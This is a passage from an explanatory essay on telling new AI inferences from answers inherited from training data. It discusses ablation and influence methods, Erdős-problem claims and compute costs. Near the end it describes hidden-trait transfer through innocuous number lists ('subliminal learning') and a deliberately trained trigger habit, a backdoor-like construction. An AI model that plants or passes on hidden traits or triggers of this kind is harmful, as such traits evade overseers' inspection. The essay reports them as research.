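With images made only of black and white pixels, they could also look for outputs that no removal changed, and they found 14 among 3,731.

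Similarity was a poor guide to which training pictures a generated image depended on. For an image from an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the most similar training picture was *Man in Prayer*, which may be by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's work changed the image considerably. For an image from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the most similar was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

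### What removing one source at a time can't show

Zheng Dai argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if removing a piece of data doesn't change an output, that piece didn't affect it. If this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. David Gifford goes further and suggests thinking of these models as creative, because they produce new outputs instead of simply copying what they receive.

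Dai's argument is reasonable for a single artist who wants to know whether a particular image depended on their work. But the image may still depend on the artists' work as a group. A student who read the boiling point of water in fifty textbooks would know it without any one of them, but still learned it from textbooks. Likewise, a diagnosis learned from fifty copies of the porphyria passage would be "unattributable" by this test.

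Dai and Gifford limit their finding to the removal of one unit at a time, and say it doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups. They also suspect that redundancy causes the decay, because the features that matter to a model appear repeatedly in a large training set. Removing duplicates might then make outputs easier to attribute. If they are right, an output becomes unattributable because it has so many sources, rather than because it has none. Semafor's headline, *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), omits this distinction.

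The test with 96 groups doesn't settle the question, even though it removed many images at once. The groups were random, so each contained only a small share of the images that resembled one another. If fifty copies of a passage were scattered over 96 random groups, removing one group would remove about half a copy on average. Removing an artist's work is more systematic, but other artists may have painted the same subjects in a similar style.

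A better test of a group's importance is to remove everything that could have supplied the same feature. Rathi and Radford did something similar by removing medical text, and their largest models then scored around chance on medical exams. Removing any single medical page would presumably have made no noticeable difference. But as in outcome B of the hospital's experiment, the removed text may have supplied the premises and not the conclusion.

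The image results may not apply to language models. Dai and Gifford think attribution decay probably occurs in other models too, because redundancy is a property of the data, but MIT says the question is still open for large language models. There are also exceptions among image generators. Earlier research found that generators trained on around a billion images still produced near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. The hospital has to explain a single diagnosis, and an average over many outputs can't show whether that diagnosis is an exception.

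### Removing the spread-out evidence together

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a Yale study from October 2026, offers a better way to investigate a weak signal. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They scored every training sentence for how much it helped the model prefer correct examples of a pattern to faulty ones.
2. They set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the pattern itself.
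3. They removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that were left, about 2.5% of the training text, and retrained from the same starting parameters with the remaining text in the same order.
4. They tested the new model on examples that they had not used for the scoring.
5. They compared it with a model retrained without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences and retraining lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than the matched random removal, depending on the pattern, with a median of about 12 points. This confirmed that the influence was real, although it was spread over tens of thousands of sentences and the researchers' filters found the pattern in none of them.

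The sentences were also specific to their patterns, unlike generic text, whose removal would have affected all of them. Removing the group chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and only 0.3 points on other patterns, compared with the original model.

Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result either. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked closest in wording to the test examples did less harm. The influential sentences resembled the pattern mainly in structure. For 11 of the patterns, they met the structural conditions in the researchers' filters at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. One test was a choice between "themselves" and "itself" to complete a sentence about what patients who can sell a couch didn't investigate. An influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which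 also links a reflexive pronoun to its subject but has no clause like "who can sell a couch", which makes the test sentence difficult.

Direct evidence made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern, with a median of 5.7%. The models seem to have learned these patterns largely from sentences that didn't contain them. This comes closer to showing new inference than the scores alone could, but the direct evidence stayed in the training data throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the indirect evidence helped, but not that the models could have learned the patterns from it alone. Misra and Mahowald's experiment is a better test of that because it removed the direct examples first.

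There are other reasons for caution. The models had only 67 million parameters, and nobody checked a sample of the influential sentences by hand for direct examples the filters had missed. Accuracy also tended to fall furthest on patterns the models had barely learned. For those, the removal may only have shifted the models' preferences among the artificial test sentences.

The hospital could combine the two experiments. If the model still gave the diagnosis after the hospital removed everything that states or plainly implies it, the hospital would rank the remaining documents by influence, remove the top group, and compare the result with that of removing a matched random group. A much larger drop from removing the top group would confirm that the group mattered. Specialists would then have to read its documents. If they find biochemistry papers and laboratory manuals, the model probably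 inferred the diagnosis, but if they find the translated leaflet, the first removal missed a source.

### How much each result should change the hospital's mind

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much weaker influence scores are as evidence than a thorough removal. Suppose the hospital starts with a probability of 0.3 that the diagnosis is a new inference, and that weak, widely spread influence would appear in 90% of new inferences and 60% of inherited answers. The 60% figure is high because copies, documents outside the sample, and noise can produce the same pattern. All these inputs are invented, but 60% is comparable to the share of factual questions in the Cohere experiments whose answers did not appear in the top documents (45% for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one).

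With these inputs, finding weak, widely spread influence raises the probability only to

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 0.39.

The hospital then removes every known source, paraphrase and translation, and retrains the model. Suppose the retrained model would still give the diagnosis in 80% of cases where the original answer was a new inference, and in 10% of cases where it was inherited from the training data, because the search missed a source.

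| Result | Chance if new inference | Chance if inherited | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence is weak and widely spread | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Influence is concentrated in a few documents | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After weak influence, the diagnosis survives the removal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| After weak influence, the diagnosis disappears | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

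If the answer survives the removal, the probability rises from 0.39 to 0.84, a far bigger change than the influence scores produced. Concentrated influence, in the second row, would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.10, so the scores are more useful when they point to a few documents. The hospital would still have to read those documents, since they might contain only the biochemistry.

The calculation assumes that the two results are independent once we know where the diagnosis came from, but they probably aren't. A diagnosis with many copies in the training data is more likely both to show weak influence and to survive a removal because the search missed a copy. If an inherited diagnosis with weak influence had a 20% chance of surviving instead of 10%, the final probability would be 0.72 rather than 0.84. The hospital would therefore gain more from improving its search for copies before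 the removal than from computing more precise influence scores.

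## Claimed discoveries and the later search for their sources

When a company announces that its model has made a discovery, outsiders can rarely retrain the model or compute influence scores, so they look for an earlier paper instead. Since October 2025, specialists have done this many times, mostly in mathematics, where numbered lists of unsolved problems make it easy to say exactly what a model is claimed to have found.

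### Answers that were already in print

The best-known list contains problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, keeps it on a website that marks each problem as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Fortune (2025) reported. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Bloom hadn't known about them. According to The Decoder, "open" on the website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

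Weil had overstated a claim by his colleague, the mathematician Mark Sellke. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke had described the ten problems as "listed as open", and Weil later deleted the post that called them unsolved. According to Scientific American, the work began when Mehtaab Sawhney, who had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, got a reference that settled one of the problems. Sawhney and Sellke then looked for more. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten others.

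All ten answers came from existing papers, and nobody had to investigate their origin because the model's output named the papers. We can't tell from this episode whether GPT-5 could have proved the results itself, but it shows that a problem's "open" status is weak evidence that no source has the answer.

A case two months later was less obvious, because the model wrote out a proof. Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with a friend, Liam Price, posted a solution to problem 333 and called it probably the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone to search the literature harder and admitted to having "fallen for this twice now", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*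 (2026). As with AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, the existence of an earlier solution doesn't prove that the model copied it.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One test used a question from Imperial College London about pieces of DNA that are found in bacteria and behave partly like viruses. These elements build their own protein shells but no tails, and without a tail a shell can't deliver its DNA into a new cell. Yet the same elements appear in many species of bacteria. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had worked out that the elements attach to the tails of various phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and so get into the species those phages can enter. The co-scientist proposed the same explanation.

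*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a fair test because the question had taken years of experiments to answer and the answer was still unpublished. The team had held it back while a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

But the same team had reported in a 2023 paper how the elements steal phage tails, and the co-scientist was given that paper. In 2023 the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The central idea was therefore already in the paper, and the system only had to drop the restriction that had held the researchers back, which it may simply have missed. Penadés has said that everything needed was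 already published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

Hindsight could also have influenced the system's inputs. Horizons reports that people who knew the answer supplied the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* also lists web search, databases and manually submitted private documents as inputs. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that it was unsurprising for an AI to combine existing information into something new, but she thought Google's study was more of a showcase.

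The last step seems to be a new but modest inference, like the one from dexamethasone to similar steroids. A better test would leave out the 2023 paper and use an introduction written by someone who didn't know the result. Even then, the underlying model's pretraining data might have included the paper.

### Open problems as natural ablations

If nobody had solved a problem when a model's training ended, no label or other source could have supplied the solution. An open problem is therefore a natural ablation, because the solution is missing without anyone having to remove it. Like a date cutoff, it needs no search for paraphrases, and it leaves the premises in place, as the hospital would want from its second removal. It also requires no extra training and works on the largest current models, while time-limited models have to be small. The hospital can't use this method for porphyria, but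 could use it for a disease that nobody has yet recognised.

The research group Epoch AI has built a test on this principle, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom chose because they seemed the hardest and most interesting. By 29 October, people or models had solved 17 of them. Every model Epoch had tested by then had a stated training cutoff of June or earlier, so none could have learned a solution in training. During the test, the models have no internet access, only a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

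This all depends on the problem being truly open, which is more likely if the problem is famous. A solution to an obscure problem can go unnoticed for decades, but that is much less likely if hundreds of specialists have been looking for one.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, simplifies the proof and comments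 on it. One explicit version has an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough because any fixed positive ε disproves the conjecture.

It seems very unlikely that a source already contained this answer. Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, and most of them expected the conjecture to be true. The ideas that went into the answer remain to be traced.

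The proof starts from Erdős's grid, with each point (a, b) written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, is a sum of two squares in several ways (4² + 33² and 9² + 32², for example), so a circle of radius √1,105 around a grid point passes through 32 other grid points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1,105 turns all those distances into 1. Erdős got more pairs at distance 1 by using more primes like 5, 13 and 17. The model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and replaces the numbers a + bi with a sequence of more complicated number systems of rising *degree* (roughly, the number of dimensions they need). As the degree rises, each prime breaks into more factors, which produce the extra unit distances.

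| Ingredient | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Taking the points from a number system | Erdős's own grid |
| Number systems of rising degree that don't become too sparse | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Fixed primes that break up completely in all these systems | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, among others |
| A counting argument that produces numbers of absolute value 1 | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different purpose |
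| Letting the degree rise in order to get many unit distances | None identified |

Even the last row has precedents in related work, since mathematicians had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. But Will Sawin gives a good reason to think the literature did not plainly imply the answer. Replacing a + bi with any other single number system and letting the grid grow gives Erdős's old bound again. That calculation gives no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked without success for a counterexample among systems of limited degree, and had also thought of letting the degree rise, but that approach is hard to think through and often doesn't work out.

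Others think the distance was shorter. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that a few hints would help a lot here, such as to look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and try systems of rising degree. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do so, just as nobody had a reason to bring together the research on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome before Swanson. The disproof is a new inference by the definitions used here. It has far more links than Swanson's, and nearly all of its materials come from earlier work.

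The nine mathematicians could also consult the model's written reasoning. Arul Shankar reports that most of it consists of attempts to find a counterexample, and that the model tried many ideas quickly before settling on the one that worked. Victor Wang thinks the reasoning likely shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood notes that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite the closely related literature. Colleagues would assume that a human author who left out this literature had never seen it, but the omission is not evidence that the model worked independently, because it was trained on nearly everything.

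A second system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later reached the same central construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that it did so without internet access, over 15 rounds of exploration. If Gemini's training data ended before May, this supports the view that previously published ideas were enough to find the construction. However, the experimenters already knew the conjecture was false, and Gowers counts "look for a counterexample" as a valuable hint, because it contradicts what most experts believed.

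### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, held that if a map built from polynomials has a *Jacobian determinant* that is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial map undoes it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

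On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture for maps with three variables. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker and noted that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

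If any source had contained this counterexample, the conjecture would not have stayed famous. The blogger John D. Cook reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) that when asked about the discovery a couple of days later, Claude insisted that no counterexample was known. This is weak further evidence that the training data lacked the answer, since a model trained on one obscure counterexample and a thousand papers that call the problem open could say the same.

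The ingredients of the Jacobian counterexample are harder to trace than those of the unit distance result. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not tell how Alpöge and the model had found the example. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could have reached a counterexample with very elementary mathematics. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), David Speyer found a geometric explanation within four days, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. People worked out both routes after they had the answer. The routes show that old mathematics was sufficient, but the model may have taken a different one.

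### How often an earlier solution turns up

Famous problems are exceptions, so it helps to look at results across a whole list. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 212 answers looked potentially correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 correctly answered the question he intended.

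For five of the 13, Aletheia had found the solution in the literature. It had written its own solutions to the other eight, and the team then found published solutions to four of those. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had answered a question posed by Erdős. Problem 397, another of the four, was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

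The researchers checked Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had pulled these four solutions directly from the published ones. They accept that it may have absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The number of solutions that seemed new fell from nine to four as more people searched. The researchers find it plausible that people had also discovered the remaining four and never bothered to publish them, in which case Aletheia still would not have inherited its answers from them.

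Tao and colleagues kept a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems until the end of June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries in which people played no significant part:

| Comparable earlier work | Problems |
|---|---|
| Not found | 57 |
| Found afterwards | 24 |
| Known beforehand | 37 |

Assuming no problem appears in both of the first two rows, 81 results at first seemed to have no precedent, and searchers later found one for 24 of them (30%). The true share is probably higher, because searchers may have missed some. If they find 70% of the precedents that exist, about 34 of the 81 results have one, including roughly ten of the 57 for which none has been found. If they find only half, 24 of those 57 have one. However, "comparable" earlier work doesn't necessarily contain the answer. The figures are also rough because the list includes partial, unverified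 and incorrect results.

Problem 728 shows how an entry reaches the first row. Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found precedents for such claims, searched for one and found none, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that nobody can prove none exists. Tao noted that there were similar results with similar proofs. Barreto, who is also one of Feng's co-authors, says the argument closely follows earlier human work and seems inspired by Carl Pomerance's. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore probably reached a new answer using a mostly existing method.

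### Which cases become known

Companies choose which results to announce, so we can't tell from the published cases how often a model makes a new inference when it needs one. After OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In October OpenAI released 372 more results, selected from attempts on about 4,000 problems. This selection doesn't make any single proof less new.

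Large releases also make sources harder to trace. Feng and colleagues had only a handful of solutions to check, and searching the literature still took them longer than any other step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. For the rest, nobody outside the company can do what Shankar and Wang did with the unit distance proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations in future releases.

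Checking a proof by computer doesn't show where it came from. Programs such as Lean confirm that a proof establishes a precisely stated theorem, whether the proof is original or copied. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a tool that writes machine-checkable proofs, together produced the same counterexample to problem 397 as Aletheia had. The counterexample was correct, but it was still a variant of the 2012 test question.

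The answer to an open problem is absent from the training data, but all the ingredients are still there. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed removing those too, in what *From Solvers to Research* calls an "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would get only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using theory that others had spent decades building. Sarnak has not reported running the test. A success would be far stronger evidence of new inference than the unit distance proof, but a failure would prove little, as with Yang's forget-closure.

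## Cost and reliability on the largest models

The models that people credit with discoveries are far larger than those in most of the experiments described so far. No published ablation seems to cover a model near the frontier, mainly because of the cost.

### What each test would cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

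cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of a processor-hour.

The cost estimate is based on the H800, a processor with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of this peak and that each processor-hour costs $1.50 to $3. At 25% and $2, the run takes about 189,000 processor-hours and costs about $380,000. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $200,000 to $940,000.

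The hospital's smallest adequate ablation needs 15 such runs, five on each of three versions of the data, and costs $5.7 million in total. Each additional suspected source adds ten runs, five with the suspected text removed and five with matched random text removed instead.

The largest models cost far more to train. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates, in which the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. At $400 million a run, 15 runs would cost $6 billion, more than the roughly $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on all research and development computation in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Waiting for prices to fall is unlikely to help, because an older Epoch AI analysis found that the cost of a frontier run had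 grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Influence methods avoid most of these runs. Computing a document's gradient takes about as much compute as training on the document once, so scoring the whole corpus takes about as much as training on it once. Estimating the curvature adds to this. But the company can score the documents for many questions in the same pass, which greatly reduces the compute per question.

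| Test | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model that cost $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.38 million | $400 million |
| Smallest adequate ablation (15 runs) | $5.7 million | $6 billion |
| Each further suspected source (10 runs) | $3.8 million | $4 billion |
| Scoring every document, for all questions asked together | about $0.4 million | about $400 million |

A measured time agrees fairly well with this estimate. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed 68 hours on one H200 processor to compute gradients for 2.2 million examples, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens, with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. At that rate, 4 trillion tokens would take at least 120,000 processor-hours, or $240,000 at $2 an hour.

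### Storing the gradients

If the company wants to ask more questions later without repeating the pass, it has to keep the gradients. If it compresses each document's gradient to 65,536 two-byte numbers, one document takes 131 kilobytes and ten billion documents take about 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes). The company also has to read all of this back for every new batch of questions. In the OLMo 3 experiment, an earlier method took 13 minutes to load and score a store of about 1.8 terabytes. At that speed, one machine would need nearly a week for 1.3 petabytes, though many machines could share the work.

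LoRIF shrinks the store by approximating each layer's compressed gradient as a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A 128-by-128 table has 16,384 entries, but the column and row together have only 256. For OLMo 3, this made the store 20 times smaller, while the method's score on a version of Chang and colleagues' test with one extra training step fell only from 0.55 to 0.50. With less severe compression elsewhere, LoRIF scored 0.99 and still took less than half the original space.

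### What researchers have scored so far

Published attribution work has covered very large models or very large collections of text, but not both. Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion parameters by scoring only a sample of the pretraining data. Chang and colleagues scored their whole corpus, but with an 8-billion-parameter model. For the largest OLMo model it covers, OLMoTrace searches training data about 29 times as large as Chang and colleagues' corpus.

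Li, Le and colleagues also applied LoRIF to Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Indexing 3.8 million examples took up to 200 hours on two processors, which would cost about $800 at $2 an hour per processor. The index held only fine-tuning examples, so searching it couldn't reveal a porphyria chapter in the pretraining data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ran on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four processors. It was 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest competing software, but each of these runs scored only 512 sequences of text because it was meant to measure speed.

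### How accurate the cheaper scores are

Researchers can check the scores thoroughly only on models small enough to retrain many times. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on different data and correlated each method's predictions with the real results. MAGIC, which follows the whole training run exactly, reached a correlation of 0.98, and SOURCE reached 0.39. EK-FAC and TrackStar, the two methods researchers have used on pretraining data for models with billions of parameters, scored lowest, at 0.26 and 0.18.

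MAGIC would be very hard to use on a full pretraining run because each question would take more computation than a training run. It has to replay the run and then work backwards through it for every question, whereas EK-FAC can handle many questions in one pass. MAGIC also needs saved states of the model. The Bergson software can limit these to roughly the square root of the number of training steps, or about 1,000 for a run of a million steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each state would take about 84 gigabytes, assuming four bytes for each parameter and for each of the optimiser's two running averages. The total would be about 84 terabytes, which a large company could store easily.

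The dattri-LLM software includes the method that Deng and colleagues designed for the AdamW optimiser. On GPT-2, this method predicted the effects of leaving out single sequences with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.83 for MAGIC, and took less time than MAGIC. But the training run had only 16 steps, and the method's error grows with the number of steps, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for pretraining.

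In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on models they had pretrained from scratch, with up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18 billion tokens of training data. STRIDE learns small adjustments to a model's internal activity that imitate the effect of training on particular subsets of the data, then works out which examples best explain those effects. For the largest model, this took 9.9 hours on one processor, compared with an estimated 52 hours for a gradient method. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.17 with the results of retraining, the highest of any method they tried, but simple word matching reached 0.09. Random variation between training runs probably lowered all the correlations.

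STRIDE also assumes that only a few training examples matter for each answer, because otherwise it would have too little information to identify them. This may be reasonable for finding a single chapter, but STRIDE can't be used to test whether influence is widely spread, because the method favours solutions in which only a few examples matter.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small model to predict which examples a gradient method would rank highly. The trained model then scores examples without computing gradients. It was 35 times as fast as a gradient method running on the 4-billion-parameter model being explained. In a test on invented facts, Influcoder placed 46% of the relevant examples in its top fifty, compared with 50% for a gradient method and 35% for keyword search. Its accuracy drops sharply on text unlike its own training examples, and a chapter on a rare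 disease could easily be such text. It also learns the gradient method's mistakes.

### Using a small model in place of a large one

The company could instead run the ablation on a much smaller model, called a *proxy*, and assume that the large one would respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption by training models of several sizes on ten collections of text. Collections that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, although the small one used 175 times less computation. At that ratio, 15 proxy runs use about 9% as much computation as one full run.

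The proxies were informative even on tests where they did no better than guessing. So even if a proxy never names porphyria, the hospital could still use it to measure whether removing the chapter makes the word less probable. In an experiment with image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the model they wanted to explain. The scores' correlation with the large model's behaviour fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, though 0.21 was already low.

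There are good reasons to doubt that this would work for porphyria. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters, were much less reliable on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. The researchers also changed whole collections of text, which may be a poor guide to how a model responds to losing one chapter. Their largest language model had 760 million parameters, so the hospital would be extrapolating to a model far larger than any they tested.

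A proxy may also lack the ability the hospital wants to test. Suppose the large model worked out the diagnosis from scattered facts, while the small model can only repeat the chapter. Once the chapter is removed, the small model can no longer give the diagnosis, and the hospital wrongly concludes that the large model got it from the chapter. Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract in larger models, which makes this error more likely. If the proxy still gives the diagnosis after a thorough removal, that is better evidence about the large model, which can presumably make any inference the small one can.

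### Training after pretraining

Companies now train a model in several stages, often with different data and a different loss in each. Influence formulas usually describe one stage, so low scores for every fine-tuning example don't rule out influence from the pretraining data. An ablation that removes a chapter from the pretraining data also has to repeat all the later stages. Otherwise it might miss that fine-tuning restores the diagnosis, or confuse the effect of the missing chapter with the effect of missing fine-tuning.

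In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Suppose the company rewards diagnoses that a urine test later confirms. The model tries several, happens to write "porphyria" for one patient, and receives a reward. Its training data now contains the right diagnosis, but the model wrote it. If we treat that output as a source, almost everything learned this way counts as inherited. It's more useful to ask why the model first wrote "porphyria", and whether any earlier text had linked porphyria to the patient's symptoms.

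Deleting the chapter would also change what the model writes during reinforcement learning, so the company would have to rerun that whole stage. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses processors much less efficiently than pretraining does, so each rerun would cost more than the same number of operations in pretraining.

Attribution scores don't yet offer a dependable alternative. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a critical gap in attribution research. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several existing methods on a habit deliberately trained into a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so that its cause was known. Early in training, the model received a bonus for some of the outputs in which it wrote the nonsense word "QZXBT". It then tended to write this word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz".

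Retraining clearly showed that the outputs that had earned the bonus caused the habit. In a closely matched version of the experiment, removing them made the habit less frequent by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points with three seeds, while removing the same number of other outputs had no effect.

The attribution methods identified the period of training that mattered, but within that period they were no better than guessing at picking out the outputs responsible. Overall, about 40% of the outputs they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% for guessing. But ranking training steps only by the size of their gradients, without reference to the habit, did as well or better with two of the three seeds. When Nautiyal scored outputs one by one, the results changed from seed to seed, and even between two sets of outputs from the same model. Gradients for the nonsense word alone gave a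 more consistent signal, so scoring single tokens may eventually work better.

### Knowledge from teacher models

A teacher model trained on the porphyria chapter can restate the diagnosis in different words in text used to train another model. Companies use such *synthetic data* widely, and Denain and Wu list generating it among the companies' main research costs. If the hospital's supplier deletes the chapter but keeps ten thousand case notes written by that teacher, the retrained model may still diagnose porphyria, and it will look as if the model inferred the diagnosis without having been taught it.

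A supplier that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model has no access to the teacher model's training data. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A supplier may also train on another model's outputs without knowing it. The Chinese model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this very weak evidence of deliberate copying because the web now contains so much AI-generated text.

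In these cases, a careful reader could at least find porphyria in the teacher's output. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, even a careful reader could not find the trait in the output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open model with 7 billion parameters.

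It is unclear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to find it when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it probably matters less when one company trains on another's outputs. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results with its models are hard to interpret. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a diagnosis, so the effect may not extend to diagnoses.

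Still, subliminal learning exposes a weakness in the definition of an inherited answer. A list of numbers neither states nor plainly implies anything about porphyria. If a student learned the diagnosis from such a list, the definition, read literally, would class the diagnosis as a new inference, even though a specialist's knowledge had reached the student through the teacher. A sensible fix is to count the teacher's training data as one of the student's sources. A full ablation would then remove the chapter from the teacher's data, retrain the teacher, use it to regenerate the synthetic data, and train the student on the result.

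### Searches and unwritten reasoning

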